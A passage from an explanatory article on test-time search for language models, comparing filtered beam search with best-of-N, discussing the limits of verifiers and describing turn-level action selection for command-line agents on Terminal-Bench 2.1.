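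The cause is a huge number of very unlikely tokens. A token that appears once in 625 samples gets an estimated probability of 1/625, even if its true probability is one in a billion, and such tokens can crowd out the correct one. Discarding tokens that appear too rarely reduces the number of samples needed to roughly C, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bad cases require a vocabulary far larger than 50⁴, or about 6 million, whereas Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 150,000 tokens. They are more realistic if each "token" is a whole reasoning step.

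For long answers, this filtered beam search has a large theoretical advantage over best-of-N. If every correct token has a probability of 1/2, a model writes a correct 20-token answer about once in a million attempts, while a token-by-token search only has to find one likely token at a time. But the proof assumes that the correct partial answer is more probable than any other of the same length, by a margin that grows with length. The correct next token is then always the most probable one, so a program that could read the exact probabilities would find the answer by always choosing that token. The theorem therefore doesn't cover problems where the model gives a wrong step the highest probability, which are the problems that need a verifier.

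### Where step-by-step selection helps

Later results are more favourable to search, though most come from small budgets. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a language model judge to score partial answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100. Beam search improved in every setting as the budget rose from 4 to 20 continuations per step. It usually did better than writing a single answer directly, but it did worse with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, especially at the smaller budgets. Best-of-N improved more consistently. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, still lists the gap between learned and perfect verifiers among the main obstacles and warns that extra search can lower accuracy.

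Tree search is also difficult for agents that carry out tasks on a computer, because trying another branch requires restoring the computer to an earlier state. This may be impossible once the agent has changed files on someone's machine. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) avoided the need to restore earlier states by choosing among possible actions before carrying one out. At each turn, one language model proposes four or eight actions, and a second model picks the one that the agent carries out.

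The tests used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of long command-line tasks, and two models to propose actions, Qwen3.6-35B and K2-Horizon-375B, which complete about 47% and 73% of the tasks on their own. Selecting among the proposed actions improved accuracy by 5–10% and made results more consistent between attempts. The agents also finished in fewer turns, tested their work better and repeated failed commands less often. With only two proposals per turn, the results were about the same as without selection.

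Bhandari and colleagues also give a condition for improvement. Let A(s, a) be the expected gain from taking action a in state s and then continuing as the original agent would. Selection does no harm overall if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \ge 0$$

where the average is over the states that the *new* agent visits and the actions the selector picks there. As with VGB's second theorem, accuracy on the old agent's states is not enough. Suppose the selector gains 0.02 per choice in familiar states and loses 0.5 in unfamiliar ones. If 1% of the states are unfamiliar, the average is about +0.015. If the selector's own choices raise that share to 10%, the average is about −0.03, and the agent does worse than it would without selection.

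The selectors in these experiments were stronger than the models they guided. One of them, Kimi-K3, completes about 88% of the tasks alone, more than K2-Horizon would complete even with a gain of 10 percentage points. The experiments therefore show that a stronger model can improve a weaker one's choices without being trained as a verifier, but not that a model can improve by judging its own proposals. The method needs several proposals and a call to the selector at every turn, and the researchers describe it as more of a thought experiment than a practical approach for now.
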